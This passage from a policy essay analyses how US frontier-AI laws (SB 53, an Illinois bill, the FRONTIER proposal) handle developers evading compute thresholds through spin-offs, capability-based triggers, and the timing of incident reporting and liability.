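A genuine spin-off is harder to deal with. Suppose Firm A moves its next training run into a new company, keeps 30% of the shares and signs a contract to be its only customer. The new company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the run, but Firm A's revenue counts toward the new company's total only if Firm A controls the new company or the two have a common controller. SB 53's definitions don't specify how much influence amounts to control. FRONTIER would at least make some of these transfers visible, because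 a large developer would have to renew its registration by the day it transferred ownership of a frontier model.

Illinois adds a safeguard by defining a person to include a group "acting in concert". A court could use this to treat Firm A and the new company as one developer. The same words could cover two subsidiaries that split a training run to keep each below 10^26 operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to handle evasion as they do in other areas of law. Courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners when the owners abuse it, and labour law can treat closely linked firms as one employer. An artificial restructuring would also be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right about sham subsidiaries, but their argument is weaker for a new company with its own investors and a real business purpose.

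### Waiting for a dangerous capability

A law could instead impose duties when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, however small its developer. King proposes adding this trigger to FRONTIER's compute threshold. The Commerce Department would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on one of them would count as a frontier model. A House bill from June would tie a narrower duty to capability by requiring frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

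Capability can also be measured relative to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That definition adjusts as AI improves, but it makes a developer's status depend partly on what its rivals release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to a capability trigger is that experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They think it unwise to make a law's coverage depend on questions that the law should help to answer. They add that such a trigger would give developers a reason not to test their models, since a bad result would bring new duties. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring all large developers to test their models and then using the results to decide which further duties apply. Small developers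 would still have a reason to avoid testing, unless a regulator could test their models itself.

A capability trigger can work for duties that can wait for a test result, such as limiting access to a model. It comes too late for securing the weights during training or, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, for sealing the test network.

### Waiting for harm

Incident reporting usually starts even later, and some definitions delay it further. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Suppose a thief copies Firm A's weights in March and uses them in an attack that injures people in October. Firm A has no duty to report the theft under that part of the definition until October, by which time the thief may have passed on many copies. Illinois has the same condition. Under FRONTIER, the theft itself would count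 as an incident, and Firm A would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

An accident report can help prevent another accident only if the developer finds out about the first one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that other ways of monitoring the market may be necessary, especially for open models.

Liability also takes effect after harm, when a victim or a public official sues. A company that expects to pay for damage still has a reason to prevent it, but this works less well for catastrophes. A developer with $40 million in assets can't pay for $1 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for some of the small companies that size tests miss. Compulsory insurance would help victims recover more, but the law would still have to specify when a company must buy it.
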